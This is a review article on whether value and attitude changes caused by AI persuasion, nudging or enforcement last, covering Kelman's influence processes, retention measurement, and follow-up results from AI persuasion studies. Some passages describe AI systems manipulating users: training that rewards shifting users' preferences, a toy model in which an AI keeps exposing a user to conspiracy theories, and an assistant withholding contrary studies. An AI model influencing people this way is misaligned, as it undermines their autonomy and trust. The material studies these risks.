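# Value change caused by AI persuasion, nudging or enforcement: whether it lasts and whether it is the person's own

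## What it means for a value change to last and to be one's own

Value change is a shift in the general standards, such as fairness, loyalty, thrift or kindness to animals, by which a person judges particular things. Parents, teachers, churches and advertisers have long tried to change other people's values, and people sometimes try to change their own. AI systems are a new source of influence, since they can argue with a person, arrange the options the person chooses from, or block and penalise what the person does. Anyone judging such a case has to ask whether the change lasts once the influence has stopped and whether the changed value is the person's own.

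Whether a value change lasts and is the person's own matters particularly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because a system built to satisfy people's preferences may also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that common training methods can reward a system for influencing its users' preferences in ways the users may not want.

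Whether a value change lasts and whether it is the person's own are separate questions. A woman who converts to a religion in her thirties after years of reading and argument, and still practises it at sixty, has made a change that is both lasting and her own. A man whose parents punished every disagreement may still feel at fifty that dissent is disloyal, and wish he did not. That value has lasted for decades, but on most accounts it is not his own. A manager who decides after much thought to put family before work, but slides back a year later when a promotion comes, has made a change that was her own but did not last. A change can also be neither lasting nor the person's own, as when a car salesman flatters and hurries a shopper into believing that status matters more than savings, and the shopper no longer believes it the next morning.

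### Attitudes, values, preferences and behaviour

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy, a candidate or a food. Psychologists have often included durability in the definition. Erber, Hodges and Wilson cite Petty and Cacioppo's 1981 wording, "an enduring positive or negative feeling about some person, object, or issue". By that definition, a feeling that fades within a week was never an attitude. It is safer to leave duration out of the definition, because researchers should measure how long attitudes last rather than settle it by definition.

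A value is a general standard that a person uses to judge many particular things. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes, which usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations. He also holds that people rank their values by importance, and that trade-offs among competing values guide what they do. Someone who declines the roast at a family dinner, for instance, may be putting concern for others above tradition and pleasure. If Schwartz is right about the ranking, a person's values can change without the person acquiring a new one, as when someone who always cared a little about animals comes to put them above family custom.

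A preference ranks one option above another, such as lentils above beef. Researchers measure preferences either by asking people (stated preferences) or by watching what they choose (revealed preferences). Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) identify problems with both methods in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. People may misreport what they want, or answer differently when the wording changes. Inferring preferences from choices alone requires an assumption about how rational the chooser is, because the same choice could reflect a real liking or a mistake.

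Behaviour is simply what a person does.

A person can want conflicting things at the same time. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort what people want into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve some further outcome, identity, and abstract values. Craving bacon, planning to lower one's cholesterol, seeing oneself as a vegetarian, and valuing kindness to animals would each belong to a different layer, and an influence that changes one may leave the others unchanged.

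Evidence that persuasion changes attitudes therefore does not automatically show that it changes behaviour. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to AI models for about seven minutes on average. The models tried to persuade the treatment groups to sign a real petition and discussed a neutral topic with the control groups. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, and it also raised stated support for the petitions. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second. Supplying information about the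 issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes and the least effective for gaining signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

With only fifteen and eight data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the researchers measured attitudes and actions but not the general standards behind them. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring behaviour from an attitude scale. This concern has a long history. The psychologist Leon Festinger recalled coming across another author's complaint that hardly anyone had studied whether changed opinions lead to changed behaviour. He was sceptical at first, but then could not think of such a study offhand.

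Inferring people's values from their behaviour is no safer than predicting their behaviour from their values. Two people with identical shopping records may hold opposite views of what they bought. Behaviour can also change values. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone who goes a month without meat may therefore have changed their values beforehand, begun to change them because of that month, or not changed them at all.

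### Four ways to give up meat

Suppose a person eats meat most days and orders food through an AI assistant. A year later, they have stopped buying meat. Four different histories could have produced the same purchase record.

The assistant may have argued for the change over several conversations, giving reasons about animals, health or the climate, without changing the menu or the prices. This is persuasion, which means changing someone's mind through messages or conversation while their options stay the same.

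Or the company behind the app may have changed a default, so that the app now opens on plant-based meals and the meat dishes are one tap further away at the same price. This is a nudge: it changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or significantly changing incentives. Behavioural scientists call the setting in which people choose, including its defaults, the choice architecture.

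In the third history, the system rejects or heavily penalises any order that contains meat. Enforcement produces a behaviour by blocking or penalising the alternatives. It can succeed completely without changing the person's opinion of meat.

Finally, the person may have decided, without prompting from the assistant, to become someone who does not eat meat, and then asked it for recipes and reminders. This is a chosen change, meaning a change in values or character that the person set out to make, even though the assistant helped with it.

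Real cases will often mix these histories. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical user, Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant blocks her requests, but it does so to serve her own aim, so the change counts as chosen, at least until the day she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The comparison doesn't depend on whether giving up meat is right, since the same four histories could lead a vegetarian back to eating it.

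### Compliance, identification and internalisation

*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes three ways people accept influence, which can be used to predict which of these changes will outlast their source. In compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and need not believe the view they express. In identification, a person believes a view because it belongs to a relationship that forms part of their self-image, such as that of disciple to teacher or member to group, and the belief depends on that relationship. In internalisation, a person adopts a view because its content fits the values they already have.

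Herbert Kelman at first distinguished only between conforming in public and accepting in private. In *Processes of Opinion Change*, Kelman (1961) explains that reports of "brainwashing" in Communist China persuaded him that this distinction was incomplete. The prisoners were doing more than conforming, because their underlying beliefs had changed. Yet the new beliefs were isolated from the rest of their values and depended heavily on outside support. He came to treat such cases as identification, with prisoners trying to regain a severely threatened sense of self by adopting their captors' attitudes.

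Each process has its own source of power, its own conditions for the behaviour to appear and its own way of ending.

| Process | What gives the influencer power | When the new behaviour appears | When the person abandons it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Control over rewards, punishments or available options | When the influencer can observe it or is likely to find out | When it no longer seems the best way to win rewards or approval |
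| Identification | A relationship the person wants to have or keep | When that relationship is active in the person's mind | When it no longer seems to sustain a satisfying relationship |
| Internalisation | Credibility, through expertise or trustworthiness | When the issue touches the values behind it | When it no longer seems the best way to serve those values |

Kelman tested the middle part of this scheme in a 1958 experiment, which he later summarised in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as powerful, with control over things the students needed, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as low in all three qualities. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one while the speaker was watching and prominent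 in their minds, one while the speaker was prominent but not watching, and one while the speaker was neither. Opinions taken from the powerful speaker appeared only under surveillance. Those taken from the attractive speaker appeared whenever the speaker was prominent, and those taken from the credible speaker appeared in all three conditions. This is good evidence about what the new opinions depended on, but weaker evidence about duration, since an opinion that persists without an audience may still fade over the years.

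For the person who gave up meat, the scheme's clearest prediction is about enforcement. Kelman says that blocking alternatives can produce compliance, so the person should start eating meat again once the block is removed. If an assistant logs every purchase, this prediction is harder to check, because compliance can continue for as long as the monitoring does. Five years without meat under a working block are no evidence that the person would still avoid meat without it.

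If the assistant persuades the person because it is credible and connects meat to something they already care about, the new view should outlast the conversations and affect what they order in restaurants the assistant knows nothing about. If the person has instead grown attached to the assistant and gave up meat to suit that relationship, the change may fade when the company retires the product. Kelman's scheme fits the other two histories less well because he designed it for a persuasive message from one party to another. A default may work on someone who never notices an influencer, and a chosen change may have no outside influencer at all.

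Kelman also warned that the three processes seldom occur in pure form. Later theorists arrived at similar groupings. In *Attitude change*, Wood (2000) saw contemporary theories converging on three motives: keeping a coherent and favourable view of oneself, staying on good terms with people who can reward or punish, and understanding the issue itself. These match Kelman's list only loosely, but the practical lesson is the same: a person's reason for accepting an influence affects how much of the resulting change lasts.

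Internalisation is a reason to expect a value change to last, but it doesn't settle whether the change is the person's own. A new view can fit a person's existing values perfectly even if those values came from pressure or deceit. Kelman refused to equate internalisation even with rationality, and gave the example of an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit a paranoid view of the world.

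### Persistence, resistance and reversibility

"Lasting" can mean at least three things. Persistence is how much of a change remains some time after the influence has stopped. Resistance is whether the change survives a counterargument or some other attempt to undo it. Reversibility is whether the person could go back if they wanted to.

A person may hold the new view of meat for ten years among friends who share it, then drop it at the first serious objection. The view persisted, but it was not resistant to challenge. Someone else may defend the view well on the evening of the conversation and lose interest by winter. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue on similar grounds that attitude strength is an umbrella term for separable outcomes with different causes, rather than a single property. If they are right, a test of resistance cannot replace a follow-up months later.

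A value change is reversible if the person could undo it, whether or not they ever do. Someone who has avoided meat for thirty years may still be free to go back to it, while someone who wants to go back after two years may find that meat now disgusts them.

A toy model from Carroll and colleagues shows how a conviction can look stable only because the influence behind it never stops. In the model, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which puts him in an "influenced" state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. If the system exposes him at every step, Bob remains a conspiracy theorist throughout, even though he would revert as soon as it stopped. It is also hard to tell whether changes caused by personalised feeds and assistants that people use every day would last on their own, since the influence may never pause long enough for anyone to find out.

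### Autonomy, endorsement and manipulation

Autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values, though philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own. Endorsement is approving, on reflection, of having a value or of how one came to have it. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing, exploiting or subverting a person's judgement, and accounts differ on which of these makes influence manipulative.

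A person can endorse a value without endorsing how they came to hold it. Franklin and colleagues use separate terms for these two attitudes. Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have, and preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences form. The person whom the assistant persuaded may be glad to care about animals but still object to how they came to care if they learn that the assistant held back every study that pointed the other way. That objection concerns the legitimacy of the change, meaning whether the process that produced it was acceptable, regardless of the resulting value.

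## How to measure whether a change lasts

Suppose the company behind the food app wants to know whether its assistant's arguments against eating meat have a lasting effect. Asking users a year later what they think of meat won't settle it, because some of them would have changed their minds anyway. The usual method is a randomised experiment with repeated measurement, which runs in this order:

1. Ask everyone for their view before the assistant mentions meat.
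2. Assign people at random to a treated group, which will hear the arguments, or a control group, which will not.
3. Give the control group an equally long conversation with the same assistant on another subject. Researchers call this an active control. Both groups then spend the same time with an AI and fill in the same questionnaires, so only the arguments differ.
4. Ask everyone again straight after the conversation.
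5. Stop the influence. If the assistant keeps bringing up animal welfare at dinner time, later answers will reflect the reminders as well as the original conversation.
6. Ask everyone again at several later dates.

A single follow-up, such as the one at 14 to 16 days in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), cannot show whether a change has levelled off or is still fading.

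### The retention ratio

The retention ratio is the share of the immediate effect that remains at follow-up:

retention ratio = (treated average − control average at follow-up) ÷ (treated average − control average straight after)

In an invented example, several hundred meat eaters rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that killing animals for food is wrong. The treated and control groups both start at an average of 30. Straight after the conversations, the treated group averages 50 and the control group 30, a difference of 20. Three months later the averages are 40 and 32, a difference of 8. The retention ratio is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4, so 40% of the effect remains. Without a control group, the company would have seen a 20-point rise shrink to 10 points and concluded that half the effect had lasted.

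The immediate and later effects should be calculated from the same people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this by recalculating the immediate effect for only those who answered again five to ten months later. Researchers should also report the size of both effects, not just the percentage that lasts, since 80% of a 2-point effect is less than 20% of a 20-point one.

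The ratio becomes unreliable when the immediate effect is small, because a slight error in measuring that effect can change the result enormously. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) instead estimates directly how much of the earlier change carries over into the later one, because this method has greater statistical power. However, anything that affects people's answers both straight after treatment and at follow-up, but not beforehand, can distort the estimate, as *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) points out. That study took its first two measurements only minutes apart, which left little time for anything else to affect the answers.

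### An experiment on psychology myths

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) followed the full procedure with 375 adults who believed at least one popular myth about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Participants rated 16 of these myths from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers targeted the one each person rated highest.

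The researchers assigned 125 people to each of three groups. In the first, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the person's myth over three rounds of conversation. The second group read a textbook-style passage on the same topic. The third, an active control group, discussed healthcare, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs with the same model for three rounds, and the researchers adjusted its instructions so that it produced a similar amount of text. Everyone rated the myths again immediately afterwards, at 10 days and at two months. The experiment concerns factual beliefs rather than values, but it shows how a retention figure can mislead.

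These are the average ratings of the targeted myth among the 311 people who answered every time:

| Arm | Before | Straight after | 10 days | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

In October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues reanalysed the data in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, using all 375 participants and adjusting for their starting beliefs. The gap between the AI correction and the unrelated chat was 36.6 points immediately afterwards, 29.6 at 10 days and 20.8 at two months. Dividing each later gap by the first gives a retention ratio of 0.81 at 10 days and 0.57 at two months.

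The gap between the groups narrowed by about 16 points, but the corrected group's average belief rose by only 6.0. The rest of the narrowing, about 62%, came from the control group, whose belief fell by 9.8 points although nobody had argued with them.

Without a control group, the change would look much more lasting. In the table, the corrected group's average fell by 38.9 points at first and was still 34.1 points below the start at two months, so 88% of the change would appear to have lasted.

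The fall in the control group also makes it harder to compare treatments by their retention ratios. Belief rose by similar amounts after the AI correction (6.0 points) and the textbook passage (4.5 points), but the textbook's ratio is lower, at about 0.47. The textbook's immediate effect was smaller (26.8 points), so the same fall in the control group removed a larger share of it.

### Regression to the mean

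People believed a myth less after a chat about cats. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that part of the fall may be regression to the mean, in which people picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time.

Suppose 1,000 people rate their enjoyment of meat, with an average of 50, and a researcher invites back only those who answered 90. Some of them always enjoy meat that much, but others would normally answer 80 and had just come from a barbecue. A month later the barbecue no longer affects their answers, so the group's average drops to 82 without any persuasion. If the group had talked to a chatbot in between, a researcher without a control group would have attributed the 8-point drop to the chatbot. If the researcher had instead invited back people who gave very low ratings, their average would have risen.

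The size of the drift depends on how closely people's answers on the two occasions match. In the simplest case:

expected later score = overall average + correlation × (first score − overall average)

With a correlation of 0.8, the example gives 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82.

Corbett and Tangen selected extreme scores by targeting each person's highest-rated myth. The control group's average for the other 15 myths barely moved, from 43.7 at the start to 42.7 at two months, so these people had not become more sceptical of psychology myths in general. In pilot testing, ratings of the same statement 10 days apart correlated at 0.73 on average. If every statement had the same average and spread, the formula would predict that the control group's rating of the targeted myth would fall from 89 to about 78 by day 10. It fell to 77.7. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect, because a person's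 strongest myth is often one that many people believe. Other causes may have contributed. For example, all participants had to write down why they believed their myth, and some may have begun to doubt their reasons.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, regression to the mean should affect all the arms and does not by itself create a gap between them. But it does make the corrected group's 6-point rise harder to interpret. If that group would also have drifted down by about 10 points without the correction, the correction lost nearly 16 points of its effect. If the correction had already removed the exaggerated part of people's ratings, those ratings had less room to drift down, and the true loss may be closer to 6 points. The group averages are consistent with both explanations. The ratio of 0.57 estimates how much difference the correction still made compared with an unrelated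 chat, not the share of corrected people who stayed corrected.

### Dropout

When some people skip the follow-up, the group's average can change even if nobody's views do. Suppose an assistant moves 50 people by 20 points each and has no effect on another 50, so the average effect is 10 points. If 25 of the unmoved people skip the follow-up, the average among the remaining 75 is 13.3, and the effect seems to have grown.

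Dropout is most likely to distort the results when its rate differs between arms, so researchers should report how many people returned in each arm and whether those who dropped out had earlier answered differently from those who stayed. In the myth experiment, 80% of the control group, 92% of the textbook group and 88% of the AI correction group were still answering at two months. Differences this large would be unusual if dropout were unrelated to the arm (p = 0.018).

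Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found no clear link between dropping out and people's beliefs before or straight after treatment. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what the people who dropped out believed two months later. The researchers therefore recalculated the results, assuming that the missing people in one arm believed the myth up to 30 points more or less than the model predicted. The gap between the AI correction and the control group narrowed in every scenario, by 9.6 to 21.6 points. The share of the narrowing that came from the control group was less certain. It fell from 62% to 39% in the least favourable scenario, but stayed above half when the researchers kept the estimated answers within the 0 to 100 scale.

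### Guessing the right answer and remembering the last one

Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want. An active control, such as a conversation about cats, doesn't fully solve this, because people who have just heard a case against meat can guess what the researchers hope to find more easily than people in the control group can.

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had an AI model coach people to recognise the limits of their knowledge, be open to opposing views and revise their beliefs when the evidence changed. The participants then rated themselves on statements such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". They could easily have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. Mahjabin and Baten cite evidence that the wish to look good doesn't unduly distort answers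 on such scales, but that evidence is less reassuring when people have just been coached in intellectual humility.

Participants may be saying what researchers want to hear if an effect appears on questions that echo the treatment but not in behaviour, or if it shrinks in a later survey that seems unrelated to the experiment. Measuring after a long delay also helps detect this. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such answers can't easily explain effects that last for months, although some participants may still remember what the study was about.

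People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent, which can make a change look more durable than it is. Seeing a question before can affect later answers in other ways too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports that its US participants did better a week later on claims they had already seen. The improvement was about the same in every condition, including the control, so it was not a lasting effect of the chatbot. Mixing new questions with repeated ones exposes this problem.

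### When "no significant decay" is not "no decay"

A small or noisy study can miss a large drop in the effect between the end of treatment and follow-up. Finding no statistically significant difference between the two measurements therefore doesn't show that the change persisted, though researchers often say it does.

Mahjabin and Baten's experiment had 400 participants, including a control group that chatted for the same length of time about unrelated subjects. On a 7-point scale, coaching raised humility scores by 0.187 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the difference was the same two weeks later. They report a retention ratio of 1.02 and, accurately, "no detectable decay". But the 95% confidence interval for the change in the effect (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of about 0.09, so the coaching could have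 lost nearly half its effect.

To show that little of a change has faded, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and then test whether they can rule out a loss that large. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

A difference that is no longer significant has not necessarily disappeared. Corbett and Tangen found a significant advantage for the AI correction over the textbook at 10 days but not at two months, and concluded that the two had "converged somewhat". In the reanalysis, the advantage was 9.8 points straight after the correction and 8.2 at two months. The confidence interval for this 1.6-point drop ran from −5.1 to 8.2, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed or held steady. Equivalence tests could rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction, but not one of more than 5, and a 7.5-point loss would have removed most of the AI's original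 advantage.

### Why a change persisted

Even a well-run follow-up measures how much of a change remains without explaining why. Suppose the food company finds that 40% of its assistant's effect remains after a year. Some users may still find the argument convincing. Others may have forgotten it but told their friends they were giving up meat, and would be embarrassed to go back. Others may have learned to cook lentils and then come to think less of meat because they no longer eat it. In Kelman's terms, some of these people may have internalised the value while others are going along with what their friends expect, and both groups could produce the same retention ratio.

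Corbett and Tangen's measurements of belief could not show why the AI correction had faded. The conversation might have made the facts feel clear without much deep thought, so that the old belief returned, or the fading might be what happens after any single lesson. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the suspected cause, for instance by giving some people the facts in a conversation and others the same facts in a fixed script, and then follow both groups for months.

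## How long opinions changed by talking to AI last

Many experiments on AI persuasion measure people's opinions only a few minutes after the conversation. A handful of research teams measured them again between ten days and ten months later. Their results agree that one conversation can still have some effect months later, but differ widely on how much of the change lasts. In the best-known study, almost all of the effect remained after two months, while in the longest, about one-seventh remained after five to ten months.

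These studies mostly measured beliefs about facts and attitudes towards policies rather than values, which may be harder to change.

### Conspiracy theories after two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, challenged the common view that people keep believing conspiracy theories despite contrary evidence because the theories meet psychological needs, such as control or certainty. They suspected that earlier corrections were too general to work. Believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can fail to address what convinced a particular person.

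The participants were American adults who described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised each description in one sentence, and the participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people whose initial ratings leaned towards belief. They assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model, which they had given each person's reasons and instructed to argue the person out of the belief. The other 40% talked to the same model about an unrelated topic. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

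In the first study, which analysed 774 people, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did. Belief in the treated group fell by about a fifth of its starting level. Most of that group still leaned towards their theory, but about 27% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A second study with a slightly different procedure found an effect of 12.3 points.

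Costello and his co-authors contacted the first study's participants again after 10 days and two months. Average belief had barely moved since the end of the conversation. The estimated change by two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way, narrow enough to rule out a large rebound. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed they had all gone back to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points, three-quarters of the immediate effect.

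However, the main test, as the paper describes it, tracks average belief rather than the gap between the treated and control groups, so it could miss drift in the control group like that in Corbett and Tangen's data. Costello and colleagues do report the gap at both times for other conspiracy theories, which participants believed but had not discussed with the AI. Straight after the conversation, belief in these theories had fallen by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group, a gap of 6.1 points. Two months later the gap was 5.3 points, or 88% of its original size. This is better evidence of persistence than a stable average.

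### The correction to the conspiracy study

In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan describes two faults in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The rules for excluding participants differed between the paper and the analysis code, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The authors gave *Science* a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

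The researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello told the site that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate effect, although an experiment without a follow-up could not confirm the two-month result.

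On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues added correction files to their paper's public data archive. The sample in the abstract changed from 2,190 conspiracy believers to 2,044 people with complete ratings from before and after the conversation with AI. The corrected abstract still reports that belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20% and that the fall remained two months later. Only the first study had the later follow-ups, and its sample shrank from 774 to 748, so the claim about persistence is based on at most 748 people rather than all 2,044.

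The authors have also prepared replacement supplementary materials, as they would for a formal correction, but it is unclear whether *Science* has finished its evaluation or published a correction. The detailed figures above come from the original paper and may change slightly.

Members of the same team have since tested the approach on newer conspiracy theories. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 American adults, one after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and one after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The findings suggest that a single conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events, which is different from a lasting change in their opinion of the theory they discussed.

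### Political opinions after one month

Changes in political opinions have faded faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

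In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again a month after they had talked to the model GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in the other, 42%. A conversation had been 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. That implies an immediate effect of roughly 10 points, of which about 4 remained after a month.

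*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found a similar loss, with about a third of the effect remaining after a month.

A changed opinion about housing policy fades faster than disbelief in a conspiracy theory, possibly because the conspiracy study's AI answered the exact evidence on which a person's belief rested. Someone who learns that their best piece of evidence has an ordinary explanation can't easily rely on it again. An opinion about a policy depends on many considerations, and people may hear arguments for the other side the next day. But the difference between facts and policies can't be the whole explanation, because the psychology myths were also factual claims, and correcting them lost over 40% of its effect in two months.

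### Human persuaders as a baseline

To judge whether losing 60% of an effect in a month is a weakness of AI persuasion, we need to know how quickly opinion changes caused by human persuaders fade. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide the longest comparison so far between AI models and human persuaders.

In the first three of their four experiments, UK participants held typed conversations about policy with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The researchers measured agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100 and compared the results with those of people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world-class debaters:

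| Persuader | Immediate effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for persuading people. For the coaching, the researchers let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

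In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated their attitudes again. A median of 10 months had passed since the first two experiments and five since the third. Among these returning participants, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' combined effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The confidence interval for the remaining AI effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so a small part of it had almost certainly lasted. The interval for the human effect was −1.1 to 1.9 points, so that effect may have disappeared entirely.

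AI retained 14% of its effect and humans retained 5% of theirs. The data are too imprecise to show that AI's influence lasts better, since dividing the upper end of each interval by the immediate effect gives about 26% in both cases. AI and human persuasion may well fade at the same rate, with AI's effect remaining detectable because it started out larger. AI was still 1.5 points ahead of humans, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

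Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, which makes it less likely that dropout created AI's remaining lead. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments, meaning they publicly committed to a plan in advance. They did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the preregistered statistical models.

A typed chat with a stranger is also a limited test of human persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers produced durable changes in political attitudes through longer conversations with voters. The median canvasser in their own study had held around 10,000 conversations over a career, but here had to persuade people by typing. A friend who gave up meat years ago and can explain why while cooking dinner may have a more lasting influence than either the canvassers or the AI.

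### Donations and shopping choices

The petition experiments found almost no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour, so the two may also fade at different rates.

The fourth of the 2026 experiments tested behaviour directly. An AI or a professional canvasser tried to persuade participants to donate to the charity Save the Children, while a control group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI's appeals raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers' by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again, and neither appeal had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

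The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the lead remained, and perhaps none. Participants may still have cared about the charity. Some may have felt that they had already given their share, and people can think well of a cause for years without donating every time they are asked.

A person can donate once in a burst of enthusiasm, but someone who has given up meat has to make the same choice several times a day. The donation result suggests that an assistant could persuade someone to eat one vegetarian dinner without affecting what they order months later.

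A study of talking avatars seems at first to show a longer-lasting effect on choices. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) assigned 576 US participants to one of six groups. Four groups spoke to an animated AI character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Participants chose between pairs of products on a screen, without buying anything. All four characters increased the choice of sustainable products immediately afterwards, compared with both the chatbot and no conversation.

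About two months later, only the group that had spoken to the beluga still chose significantly more sustainable products than the control group. Half the original sample had dropped out by then, leaving 287 people across the six groups. The beluga group did not do significantly better than the groups that spoke to other characters, so the result doesn't show that the beluga had a more lasting effect than, for example, Greta Thunberg.

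More importantly, the researchers had offered participants another session with the same character in between, so the later choices don't reflect the first conversation alone. This makes the two-month figure hard to use as evidence of whether one chat has a lasting effect. The figure is closer to what happens when someone keeps using an assistant, although we can't tell from the study how much the extra session contributed.

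### Whether the decay slows down

The studies with usable retention figures are hard to fit on a single curve:

| Study and subject | Immediate effect, in points | Follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues: conspiracy theories | 16.8 | 2 months | Little or no detectable loss |
| Corbett and Tangen: psychology myths | 36.6 | 2 months | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): political opinions | About 10 | 1 month | 36–42% |
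| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): policy opinions, AI | 12.9 | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): policy opinions, humans | 7.3 | 5–10 months | 5% |

The simplest model of fading is a constant rate, where the same fraction of the remaining effect survives each month. If that fraction is 40%, as the 2025 political experiment suggests, the share left after ten months is:

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

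If the effect had faded at a constant rate, about a thousandth of a point would remain of the initial 12.9 points. The 2026 follow-up found 1.9 points. Some participants had waited only five months, but that explains little of the difference. At a constant rate, they would keep 1% of the effect, or 0.13 points, which is still below the bottom of the confidence interval.

A constant rate of decay calculated from the later figure doesn't fit the earlier one either. For 14% of the effect to remain after ten months, about 82% would have to last from each month to the next. The one-month follow-up should then have found about 82% of the effect, twice what it measured.

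Either the fading slows down, or the two experiments differ too much for their results to belong on the same curve.

Slowing is easy to explain. Suppose part of the change is firm and the rest is fragile. The fragile part might come from people who were carried along by the conversation, or from arguments that they soon forgot. If the firm share is *p*, and a fraction *r* of the fragile part survives each month, then after *t* months:

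share left = p + (1 − p) × rᵗ

With *p* at 0.14 and *r* at 0.30, the model gives 40% after one month, 22% after two and 14% after both five and ten. These values were chosen to fit the two studies, so the fit is not evidence for the model. Researchers could test its prediction that almost all of the loss happens in the first few months, with little difference between people followed up after five months and after ten.

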